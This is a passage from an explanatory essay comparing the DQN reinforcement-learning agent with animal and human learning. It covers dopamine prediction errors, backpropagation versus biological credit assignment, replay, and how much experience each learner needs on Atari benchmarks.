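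The order in which the dopamine signals appeared also conflicts with the standard model. In the table for the light and the juice, withholding the juice on trial 2 would cause an error of −0.5, even though the light doesn't yet cause one. The dip after a missing reward should therefore appear before the response to the cue, or at least with it. In the mice that got sugar half the time, the response to the tone appeared after an average of 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after 107. Burke and colleagues accept that a model that learned the timing of the reward later might explain this.

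These results come from mice learning a single association with their heads held still, and some groups had only five or six animals. Burke and colleagues suspect that repetition matters more for skills that require fine discrimination or movement, as many Atari games do. Their findings are compatible with much of what Campbell and colleagues found, because a circuit could calculate a temporal difference while another process, sensitive to the rate of rewards, sets how much the animal learns from it.

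### More than value

DQN's error concerns only future score, but dopamine also responds to novelty. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that new, neutral stimuli trigger dopamine release in mice, and that the response fades as the stimuli become familiar. Animals are slower to learn that a familiar stimulus predicts something important, an effect called latent inhibition. Raising or lowering the dopamine response while the mice were getting used to a stimulus changed how well they learned about it later. By contrast, if the light in the earlier example came on a hundred times without juice, every error would be zero, its value would stay at zero, and later learning would be no slower.

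Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (*Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, 2022) presented a cue after a reward instead of before it. The animals formed two associations between the cue and that particular reward, one that increased their expectation of the reward and one that reduced it. Inhibiting dopamine neurons in the time between the reward and the cue abolished both associations. Control tests indicated that the cue hadn't become unpleasant. The researchers conclude that dopamine is a general teaching signal that isn't restricted to value.

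Dudhabhate and Costa review further evidence of this kind. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and dopamine contributes to learning in experiments without any reward. Neurons that send dopamine to different parts of the brain also behave differently, and some show no sign of a reward error. These findings could still fit the idea of an error if dopamine signals errors in many kinds of prediction, including which event will come next. An animal could use such errors to learn how its world works, whereas DQN can't learn this from its error.

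Dopamine may also influence behaviour directly. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports that when extra rewards weaken a cue, mice's licking follows the size of their dopamine response more closely than the cue's learned value. In DQN, the prediction error only changes the weights, and the agent chooses its next move from its action values alone.

### What a shared error leaves open

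The learner that predicted the juice stored only two numbers and had no senses, neural network or body, yet it reproduced all three responses that made the 1997 recordings famous. DQN produces prediction errors using more than a million weights, and a monkey's dopamine neurons do something similar using predictions from the rest of its brain. The pattern is therefore evidence that a learner compares what happens with what it expected, but it doesn't show how the learner recognises the situation or how much else it knows.

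Dopamine activity that resembles a prediction error doesn't show that the animal's learning is model-free. The error depends on predictions, which an animal could make by planning as well as by gradual learning. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that when a particular food loses its value to an animal, dopamine responses to that food shrink at once. DQN would need new experience and further training before its values changed. The dopamine signal seems to draw on knowledge that DQN doesn't have, even where it follows the same equation as DQN's error.

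If ANCCR is right, the likeness would be weaker still, because animals and DQN would use different learning rules that happen to produce similar signals in common experiments. The circuit evidence and the experiment with extra rewards make this less likely, but the findings on the time between rewards show that at least the standard temporal-difference rule does not fully explain how mice learn. Even a perfect match would not show which connections a brain changes when a prediction fails. A dopamine burst reaches many synapses at once, while DQN's training program computes a separate correction for every weight.

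## How the connections change: backpropagation and replay

DQN computes one temporal-difference error for each transition it trains on, and its network has more than a million weights. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each weight contributed to the error, and so how it should change. DQN solves it with backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back through the layers. Brains face the same problem because they have many layers of neurons between the senses and the muscles, but nobody knows how they solve it.

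### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units (A and B) and one output, its estimate of the value of moving left. The input is 1, and its connections to A and B both have a weight of 2, so both units have an activity of 2. A's connection to the output has a weight of 3 and B's has a weight of −1. The estimated value is 2 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 4.

Suppose the target is 5.95, as in the earlier example. The error is 1.95, which DQN cuts to 1. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the error, the activity entering the connection, and the weights that lie between that connection and the output. With a step size of 0.01, the changes are:

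| Connection | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 3 | 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02 | 3.02 |
| B to output | −1 | 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02 | −0.98 |
| Input to A | 2 | 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 0.03 | 2.03 |
| Input to B | 2 | 0.01 × 1 × 1 × (−1) = −0.01 | 1.99 |

The estimate rises from 4 to about 4.18. The connection into A gets stronger because A raises the output, and the connection into B gets weaker because B lowers it. In DQN, the program repeats this multiplication layer by layer until it reaches the filters that process the screen.

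### Why a brain probably can't do the same

To correct the connection from the input to A, the program needed the weight of the connection from A to the output, which is 3. A synapse has no known way to detect the strength of another synapse further along. A feedback connection could carry the error from the output back to A, but its strength would also have to be 3, and would have to change whenever the forward connection's did. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* calls this the weight symmetry or weight transport problem. Nobody has found such matching connections in the brain, according to *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways*.

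The timing of backpropagation is also hard to reconcile with animal learning. The program first runs the network forwards and stores every unit's activity, then holds those activities fixed while it works backwards. An animal can't stop seeing while it learns from what it saw a moment ago. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* adds that learning signals strongly influence the activity of real neurons, whereas backpropagation doesn't affect a network's activity until the weights have changed.

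A dopamine burst avoids these problems because it broadcasts one signal to many neurons. But A and B would receive the same signal, even though one connection has to grow and the other shrink. Neurons could still learn by varying their activity at random and keeping the changes that preceded a reward. In a large network this is slow, because each neuron's effect is hard to detect among all the others. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, calls learning from such broadcast signals workable but inefficient.

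### Ways around the problem

The feedback connections may not have to match the forward ones. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) showed in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that fixed random feedback weights can carry useful teaching signals. In the example, the error might return to A through a weight of 0.5 instead of 3. During training, the forward weights adjust until the random feedback pushes them in roughly the right direction. However, the method has trouble with deep networks, with convolutional layers like those in DQN, and with data that arrive in a continuous stream, which animals have to learn from.

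Other researchers have looked for ways feedback connections could come to match the forward ones. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* proposes using the random fluctuations in neurons' firing. University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) explains that these fluctuations reveal mismatched connections, so distant synapses can align without communicating directly.

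*Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) suggests that feedback in the brain could change neurons' activity, and that the size of the change could stand in for the error, so the brain wouldn't need to send errors separately. For example, feedback might push neuron A's activity from 2 to 2.3 and neuron B's from 2 to 1.9. Each incoming synapse would then only have to move its neuron towards the new level, using information available at the synapse. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reviews several models that approximate backpropagation using only the activity of the two neurons each synapse joins. These models learn as efficiently as ordinary artificial networks.

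Some models also avoid the need for separate phases by delivering feedback to its own part of the cell. The main excitatory neurons of the cortex receive sensory signals near the cell body and much of their feedback on distant branches called apical dendrites. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a model in which these dendrites compute an error by comparing excitation from higher areas with inhibition from nearby neurons.

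### Prospective configuration

Song, Millidge and colleagues doubt that the brain approximates backpropagation at all (*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, 2024). They propose a process they call prospective configuration, in which neurons first settle into the activity that would have produced the right output, and synapses then change to make this activity more likely next time.

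Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell. They simulated this with one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, joined by weights of 1. The table shows what one update does in a simple linear version of that network, with their step size of 0.2.

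| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| What the bear experienced | 0 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation weakens the connection from the river to the hidden neuron. The expected sound and smell both depend on this connection, so the bear also expects to smell less salmon. In prospective configuration, the hidden neuron first settles at 2/3, a compromise between the river, the silence and the smell. At that level the predicted smell is too weak, so the neuron's connection to the smell output gets stronger, which offsets most of the drop in expected smell. The expected sound also changes less in this one step than under backpropagation, but it accounts for a larger share of the total change.

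In Song and colleagues' simulations, networks that learned this way forgot less when they alternated between two sets of clothing pictures, and they did better when learning from one example at a time. They also earned more reward on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole. The bear's advantage doesn't fully carry over to these tasks, because a Q-learner gets feedback only on the action it took, and nothing keeps the values of its other actions from shifting as the shared connections change. The simulated agents still used experience replay.

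Prospective configuration also accounts for some human data. In one experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was more likely to pay, and the better option occasionally switched. Brain scans suggested that when the chosen option failed to pay, people also raised their estimate of the other. A simple Q-learner would change only the value of the option it chose. A small network reproduced the human pattern when trained with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation.

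This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had given the network a hidden neuron to represent which option was better. Botvinick and colleagues describe a different kind of network, whose internal loops carry information from one trial to the next. After this network was trained with ordinary deep reinforcement learning on many related tasks, its prediction errors also reflected changes in value that it could only have inferred. The choice of network can therefore matter as much as the learning rule. Prospective configuration also has drawbacks. The simulated neurons typically needed about 60 rounds of adjustment before each change in the weights, and the networks still relied on matching forward and feedback connections.

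### Teaching signals in mouse dendrites

These theories are hard to test because nobody knows which way a given neuron should change when an animal learns a natural skill. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by designing the skill themselves. They connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of the neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. The mouse earned a reward when the pattern reached the target. The two groups were like A and B in the example, with the experimenters setting the weights to the output.

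All six mice learned the task while a microscope recorded activity near each neuron's cell body and in its apical dendrite. When the pattern was moving towards the target, dendritic signals in the helpful neurons were larger than their cell bodies' activity would predict, and those in the unhelpful neurons were smaller. When the pattern was moving away, the differences reversed. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way. When the team switched on inhibitory cells that quieten the dendrites, these signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

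The study, which *Nature* published in February 2026, is the first direct evidence that neurons in the cortex receive individual teaching signals, but it doesn't show that the cortex uses backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed the change in the error, whereas the signals in classical backpropagation follow the error itself. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the dendritic signals may have helped the mice control the pattern from moment to moment without causing synapses to change. The recorded neurons controlled the pattern directly, so the experiment can't show how credit would reach neurons several layers further back.

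In *On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience*, Duarte, Al-Hejji and colleagues (2026) accept that backpropagation is biologically implausible. They argue that models using it are still valuable because such models leave out biological details, and they point to the search for distributional codes in mice. This is a good defence of using DQN to study what a network can learn from reward, but DQN can't be evidence about how synapses change because it leaves that process out.

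### What happens when DQN loses its replay memory

DQN's learning depends on which experiences the program trains on as well as on backpropagation. Mnih and colleagues trained versions of DQN for 10 million frames with experience replay and the separate target network switched on or off. They tried three step sizes for each version and reported the best average scores.

| Game | Both | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
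|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Replay mattered more than the target network in every game except Seaquest. Without it, DQN kept only about 3% of its score in Breakout.

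Replay helps because DQN uses the same weights for every screen. If it trains only on what is happening now, then while it is clearing the last few bricks, every update fits the network to an almost empty screen. Without full walls to train on, its values for them may be badly wrong by the start of the next game. Random samples from the memory include both full and nearly empty walls, so each update fits the network to both.

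### Complementary learning systems

Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. It is the starting point of complementary learning systems, a theory of memory that James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995 and that the DQN paper cited. In one of their simulations, they took a network already trained on birds and fish and taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. The network learned quickly when trained on the penguin alone, but its knowledge of the other animals suffered. Mixing the penguin in with the other animals slowed the learning but prevented most of this loss.

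In their theory, the hippocampus can learn quickly without such losses because its activity patterns for different events overlap little. Replay then lets the cortex learn the same events gradually, mixed with other experience. This would help explain why people with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep older ones.

DQN's memory and network divide the work in a similar way, but the memory does much less than a hippocampus. An animal can act on a single experience soon after having it. DQN doesn't use its memory to choose moves, so a stored transition has no effect until the network has trained on it. The memory also holds only about 18 hours of play, so if DQN switched from Breakout to Pong, it would overwrite its last Breakout transition within a day, and nothing would then protect what it had learned about Breakout. The 2015 results don't show this weakness because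 each game had its own network.

### Replay in the hippocampus

Much of what is known about replay comes from place cells, neurons in the rat hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. While it rests or sleeps, they often fire again in the same order, but a sequence that took several seconds during the run now takes a fraction of a second. After the rat reaches a reward, they often fire in reverse order.

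DQN, by contrast, replays single transitions drawn uniformly at random, which is an inefficient way to spread value back along a path. Suppose a path has ten steps with a reward at the end, and each update sets a step's value exactly to its target. Going through the steps backwards takes ten updates. With random draws, the learner must draw the last step, then at some later point the one before it, and so on back to the first. Each of these takes ten draws on average, so the whole path takes about 100.

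Hippocampal replay is also selective. Mnih and colleagues cited an experiment in which Daniel Bendor and Matthew Wilson taught rats that one sound meant reward on the left of a track and another meant reward on the right. When they played a sound while the rats slept, replay shifted towards the matching side. Other researchers have found rats replaying routes they had never taken, apparently by joining parts of different journeys, whereas DQN can only replay transitions that happened.

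### Which memories are worth replaying

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for choosing memories in 2018, in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*. They assumed that replay updates the values of actions, and that the best memory to replay is the one that would bring the most extra reward:

value of replaying a memory = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal would get at that place because the update improves its choice there. Need is how often it can expect to be there in future, with later visits counting for less. If an update would gain 5 drops of juice per visit at a junction with a need of 0.1, replaying it is worth 0.5 drops. Replaying an update that would gain 2 drops per visit at a junction with a need of 0.5 is worth 1 drop, so the animal should replay it first.

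The rule explains why the direction of replay changes. When a rat finds an unexpected reward, gain is largest at the step just before it. Once that step has a new value, gain is largest at the step before that, so replay runs backwards. When the rat is about to set off, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay runs forwards. In Mattar and Daw's simulations, both patterns appeared in the same situations as in rats.

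The rule describes which memories would be best to replay, but doesn't explain how a brain could find them. To calculate the gain exactly, an animal would have to know the result of an update before making it. The rule also assumes that replay changes values, which the recordings alone can't establish. Interrupting the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay makes rats learn mazes more slowly, so the bursts probably matter for learning, but they might do so by strengthening a map or helping the rat plan a route. Duarte and colleagues cite a more recent model in which replay consists of imagined sequences of actions that help the animal plan.

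Mnih and colleagues suggested in 2015 that DQN's replay might also favour important events. The later agent in *Rainbow* (2017) does this by replaying transitions more often when it has more to learn from them, typically judged by the size of the last error. A transition with a large error would get high priority from this agent even if learning from it wouldn't change any choice, whereas Mattar and Daw's rule would then give it little or none.

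The *Nature* paper compared hippocampal replay with DQN's more cautiously than Kumaran and Hassabis did, calling hippocampal reactivation a "putative mechanism" for updating values. The two kinds of replay may well serve the same purpose, because both let a learner learn more from an experience than it could at the time. But they differ in what is replayed, in what order, and how it is chosen.

### Learning from a continuous stream

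An animal lives through each event once and in order, and DQN without replay fails under that condition. Other artificial agents learn well without replay. In 2016 several of DQN's developers replaced the memory with many copies of an agent that played at the same time, so that the updates came from different situations. Animals can't do that, but Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood showed in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) that a single agent can learn Atari games from each transition as it arrives and then discard it. Their main changes were to keep any one update from overshooting its target and to rescale the inputs and rewards. These agents still used backpropagation, so DQN's failure without replay comes from its particular way of learning and doesn't show that an animal would need replay to learn from a stream.

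## How much experience each learner needs

DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that this is about 924 hours of play, or 38 days without a break. The human tester practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had almost 500 times as much experience. The size of this gap depends on the agent, the game and what counts as experience.

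### Frostbite

Lake and colleagues used the game Frostbite as their main example. The player jumps between drifting ice floes, and each fresh floe adds a piece to an igloo. The player must avoid bears, geese and the water, and reach the finished igloo before time runs out. After its 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% as much as the tester.

Later versions of DQN did much better, and the best reached 96% of the tester's score, but they still learned slowly. One version's learning curve shows it below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231. Two of the paper's authors, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, also tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play. Both beat the tester's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes.

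In a more careful test, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited 127 people online to play one of four Atari games they had never played (*Human Learning in Atari*, 2017). The researchers told the players only which keys they could use, and had them play for at least 15 minutes. People usually outscore a fully trained Double DQN in two of the games and usually score lower than it in the other two.

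People scored above random play within the first minute. In three of the four games, they reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. In all four, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score the agent had after 115 hours. The comparison favors the players somewhat, because their curves show each person's best score so far, while the tester's level is an average.

The team also tested what helps people learn Frostbite so fast. The table shows the average score in a player's first game.

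| Condition | Players | First-game score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 |
| Birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred | 63 | 417 |
| Read the instruction manual first | 72 | 1,848 |
| Watched an 86-second video of another player first | 72 | 1,144 |

People who started without help needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. Those who watched the video could have copied what they saw, but the manual mostly describes the objects and the goal. Tsividis and colleagues take this as a hint that people build a model of how the game works and plan with it. Blurring the animals made no significant difference, but the water, ice floes and igloo remained easy to identify, so recognising objects may still help.

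### Human-level scores in two hours

Researchers who want agents to learn faster often use the Atari 100k benchmark. It allows an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames or 1.85 hours of play per game. The benchmark excludes games that require advanced exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

DQN was slow partly because its settings suited long training. For example, it updates its weights only once every four decisions. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) compared two configurations of Rainbow, a later relative of DQN. After 100,000 decisions, their median human-normalised scores were about 2% and 20%.

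The first agent to beat the average human score on this benchmark was EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. It is model-based. It learns to predict the results of its actions and, before each move, searches through possible sequences of moves. It builds on an earlier agent, MuZero, with three changes:

- MuZero learns its model only from rewards, values and choices of action. EfficientZero also compares its predicted internal description of the next screen with the one it computes when that screen arrives. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, whereas the score gives it one, which is often zero.
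- EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to say in exactly which frame the point will be lost.
- Stored games come from a time when the agent played worse, so their rewards can give a misleading idea of what a position is worth now. EfficientZero uses its current model to correct these values.

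EfficientZero's mean score was 194% and its median 109%. DQN had reached 220% and 96% with 500 times as much data.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) achieved a similar result without planning. Its agent, BBF, learns action values as DQN does, but with a much larger network and eight updates per decision, 32 times DQN's rate. Training this heavily on so little data can make a network fit its earliest experiences too closely, so every 40,000 updates BBF replaces the weights of the last layers with random ones and moves those of the earlier layers halfway towards random values. The network then relearns from its stored experience, and this cycle happens about twenty times in less than two hours of play. BBF also learns to predict its own future internal activity, and it did substantially worse without this task.

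### What the averages hide

Schwarzer and colleagues describe BBF as superhuman because its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of its results, is 104.5% of the human score, compared with 102% for EfficientZero. But EfficientZero beat the human score in only 14 of the 26 games, and BBF in 12. The table gives human-normalised scores for some of the games, including those of EfficientZero's successor from *EfficientZero V2* (2024). Some of the benchmark's human reference scores differ from those in the 2015 paper.

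| Game | EfficientZero | BBF | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1,432% | 1,281% | 1,383% |
| Boxing | 438% | 714% | 624% |
| Asterix | 306% | 45% | 743% |
| Freeway | 74% | 86% | 0% |
| Frostbite | 5% | 54% | 25% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15% | 26% | 29% |
| Alien | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| Seaquest | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Private Eye | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In an ordinary mean, one score as high as the one in Breakout can offset a dozen failures. The interquartile mean avoids this problem, but it also leaves out the worst quarter of the results, so an agent could score zero in six games without those zeros entering the average. Capping every score at 100% lowers BBF's average to about 66%.

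The number of games in which agents beat the human score has changed little since 2021. EfficientZero V2 beats it in 15 games, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still called that agent the state of the art a year later. The agent in *Simulus* (2025), which learns a model of each game, beats the human score in 13.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 games, with a median of 104.5% and an interquartile mean of 107%. In DQN, raising a value can also raise its target. The target network was meant to limit this feedback, but Chen, Wang and colleagues found that rewards can strengthen it. After a move to the left gains a point, the target is more likely to assume another move to the left, so it rises further. With a discount factor of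 0.99, repeated training on that one point could push the value towards 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Their agent avoids this by stopping the target from assuming the same action immediately after a reward. Their comparison doesn't include EfficientZero V2, which has a higher median of 128.6%.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the values of five BBF networks. With two updates per decision, this raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% but took about eight times as much computation. A single network about as large as the five combined reached only 72%, worse than the original, so extra size alone doesn't make an agent learn faster.

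Researchers still use far more experience on harder games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trained agents on ten challenging games for 200 million frames, as many as DQN had in 2015.

### Learning with built-in concepts

The people in the Frostbite experiment already knew that a screen shows objects, that objects can affect each other and that games have goals. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave this kind of knowledge to the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA) in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. The paper appeared in *Philosophical Transactions A* in 2026, according to Gershman Lab's *Working papers*.

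EMPA doesn't receive pixels. Its input is a list of the objects on the screen, with their types, their positions and what happens when they touch. It also starts with a small vocabulary for describing games:

- Objects can stay still, move at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid other objects.
- When two objects touch, one may push, destroy, transform or pick up the other, among other possibilities.
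- The player wins or loses when the number of objects of some type reaches zero.

This vocabulary still allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions of a game with only ten types of object. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find the descriptions that best explain what it has seen. A single contact can rule out a great many descriptions because EMPA assumes that objects of the same type always behave in the same way.

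EMPA explores by bringing together types of object that it hasn't yet seen touch. It then plans by simulating play using the most probable description of the game. The planner assigns reward to reaching useful intermediate goals, such as getting a key, and to moving closer to them.

The team tested EMPA on 90 simple games, with 300 people playing six games each. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so people couldn't recognise keys or enemies by sight. The measure of learning efficiency was

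(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

In a game called Bait, EMPA and the typical person won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the other three. Efficiency here is the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step. Winning all five levels in exactly 1,000 steps would give 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. Double DQN's result gives 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

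EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. It touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, whereas people and EMPA typically touched them only a few times. EMPA failed in many games when the researchers replaced its exploration with random moves.

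The huge gap between people and Double DQN is less informative than it seems. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, when Double DQN was still pressing buttons at random because its designers had set it to explore first. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't offer Double DQN as a serious account of human learning.

EMPA describes games in the same language in which they were written, and it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from that match. A critic in *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that much of EMPA is hard-coded, that it is tuned to its own set of games, and that the approach wouldn't be feasible for Atari. EMPA's developers also leave open whether it would work in worlds that fit its assumptions less well.

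EMPA shows that a learner with the right concepts can match human speed on these games without years of experience of its own. It doesn't show where people get such concepts. It also doesn't test how quickly a learner could find the objects in a picture, because EMPA receives the objects as input.

### Slow training that produces fast learning

A learner can also acquire useful assumptions from earlier tasks. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems in which one of two objects hid food. At first they learned each new pair slowly. After a few hundred pairs, they usually chose correctly from the second try onwards. They stayed with the object they had chosen first if it had food under it, and switched if it didn't.

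In meta-reinforcement learning, an artificial network acquires this kind of skill from rewards. Suppose it plays thousands of short games with two levers. In each game, one lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network doesn't know which is which. If the left lever gives a reward on the first pull, the probability that it is the better one rises from 50% to 90%. If it gives another on the second pull, the probability is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or almost 99%. After the same two rewards, a Q-learner that started with a value of 0.5 for the left lever and moved it a tenth of the way towards each result would only have reached 0.595.

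A network with internal loops, like the one Botvinick and colleagues describe, can learn to act as if it made the first calculation. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the network's weights over thousands of games. Afterwards the network can learn quickly with its weights fixed, because its activity carries the results of earlier pulls forward and guides the next choice.

How quickly a network learns a new task depends on the range of tasks it was trained on. There is no reason to expect a network trained only with levers to learn Frostbite quickly. DeepMind's 2023 agent AdA trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, and it adapted to new tasks there about as quickly as people did. Large reasoning models have even broader training, and the best of them need about as many steps as people to find solutions in new games (*Reason to Play*, 2026).

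Meta-learning makes it hard to give one figure for how much experience a learner needs. The lever-playing network needs two pulls or many thousands, depending on whether the count includes its training.

### Neurons in a dish

Neurons grown in a dish have no earlier experience of games. In a system called DishBrain, researchers grow human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes. The electrodes signal the position of the ball in a simplified game of Pong, and the neurons' activity moves the paddle. The electrodes then stimulate the neurons in a predictable pattern after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss.

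In 2025 Moein Khajehnejad, Brett Kagan and colleagues compared these cultures with DQN and two other deep reinforcement learning algorithms. When the algorithms played only as much as would fit into the cultures' short sessions at real-time speed, the cultures did better on several measures.

This is evidence that living neurons can change usefully after very little experience, even outside a brain. But the limit on play stopped the algorithms early in their training, when they perform worst. After less than two hours of play, EfficientZero scored 20.1 in Atari's version of Pong, where a perfect score is 21 and the human reference is 14.6. The cultures' early advantage doesn't suggest that they would ever play that well. The feedback also differed, since the neurons received predictable or unpredictable stimulation, while the algorithms received a numerical reward.

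### What to count as experience

A reviewer of the paper by Lake and colleagues objected that people and DQN aren't solving the same task, because a person comes to a new game after years of solving related problems, while DQN starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines meant to learn like people should face the tasks that people face. The table compares three ways of counting experience, with a rough estimate for a 25-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day.

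| What counts | DQN, one game | Human player, one game |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent playing the game | 924 hours | 2 hours |
| Transitions used in training, including replays | 400 million | Unknown |
| All experience since birth or the start of training | 924 hours | About 146,000 hours |

The middle row follows from DQN's settings. It makes 50 million decisions and trains on 32 stored transitions after every fourth one, so it uses each transition about eight times. These repetitions take computing time and add no new information about the game, but they matter when comparing agents. BBF played for one five-hundredth as long as DQN but made about one-sixteenth as many updates (800,000 against 12.5 million), each to a much larger network. Much of BBF's gain therefore came from training more on each piece of experience. The human figure is unknown because we can't measure how often a brain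 replays a game or what it learns each time.

The last row reverses the comparison, since the adult has had about 158 times as much experience as DQN. Very little of it was with Atari games, but it taught the person to see, to use their hands and to expect solid objects to behave in certain ways. The person doesn't have to repeat it for each further game and needs only another two hours, while DQN starts again from random weights and needs another 924. On these figures, the person's total experience, including childhood, would be less than DQN's after about 160 games.

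If evolution counts as part of an animal's experience, the engineering that went into DQN should count too. The comparison also depends on whether experience is measured in hours or in rewards, since mice can learn as much from a few widely spaced rewards as from many frequent ones in the same time.

The right way to count experience depends on the purpose of the comparison. Game time is the right measure for predicting whether a person or DQN will cope better with an unfamiliar game, and by that measure people are far ahead. It is a poor measure of whether brains have a better learning rule, because people and DQN start with such different knowledge.

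Earlier visual experience can't explain the whole gap in Frostbite, however. After 116 hours, the later version of DQN reached 19% of the tester's score, so it must already have been able to pick out something useful on the screen. It still needed another 115 hours to reach 46%, while people reached the tester's level in less than 15 minutes.

### Slow learning and its results

Lake and colleagues conclude from the learning curves that people and DQN may be learning different kinds of knowledge, using different mechanisms, or both. The best evidence for a difference comes from the first few minutes of play. A person who plays better than chance after one minute has had very few rewards to learn from, so most of what guides their play must come from something other than those rewards. An agent that still plays almost at random after two hours evidently lacks this other source of guidance.

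How long a learner takes is weak evidence of what it knows at the end. Across 55 Atari games, BBF scored about as well after two hours of training as DQN did after 500 times as much. Both learn the values of actions, and neither plans ahead. An agent can therefore learn much faster without a change in the kind of knowledge that guides its choices.

Two systems can learn equally fast but learn different things. EfficientZero and BBF played the same amount and had almost the same interquartile mean score, but only EfficientZero learned a model it could plan with.

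## Animals and agents given the same surroundings and tests

People learn Frostbite faster than DQN, but practice times can't show whether this is because of their earlier experience or because they learn in a better way. Some researchers have tried to separate these two explanations by giving animals and artificial agents the same surroundings and tests.

### The equal-experience rule

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets two requirements for judging whether a machine learns like an animal. The machine and the animal must grow up in the same environment and take the same tests. The environment must match because behaviour depends on what a learner has experienced as well as on how it learns. If a chick recognises an object from behind and a network doesn't, the network may simply have had less chance to see objects turn.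 The tests must match because scores depend on the details of a test, as they did for the chimpanzees that faced strangers through Plexiglas.

When an animal and an agent have the same experience, any difference in their behaviour has to come from how they learn or from what they had at the start. A chick hatches with an evolved brain, while an agent usually starts from random weights, so a chick that does better doesn't necessarily have a better learning rule.

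Newly hatched chicks suit this kind of experiment because researchers can control everything the chicks see. Automated chambers can also track a chick day and night and run hundreds of trials with it, which makes its behaviour much easier to measure than a human baby's.

### Chicks raised with one object

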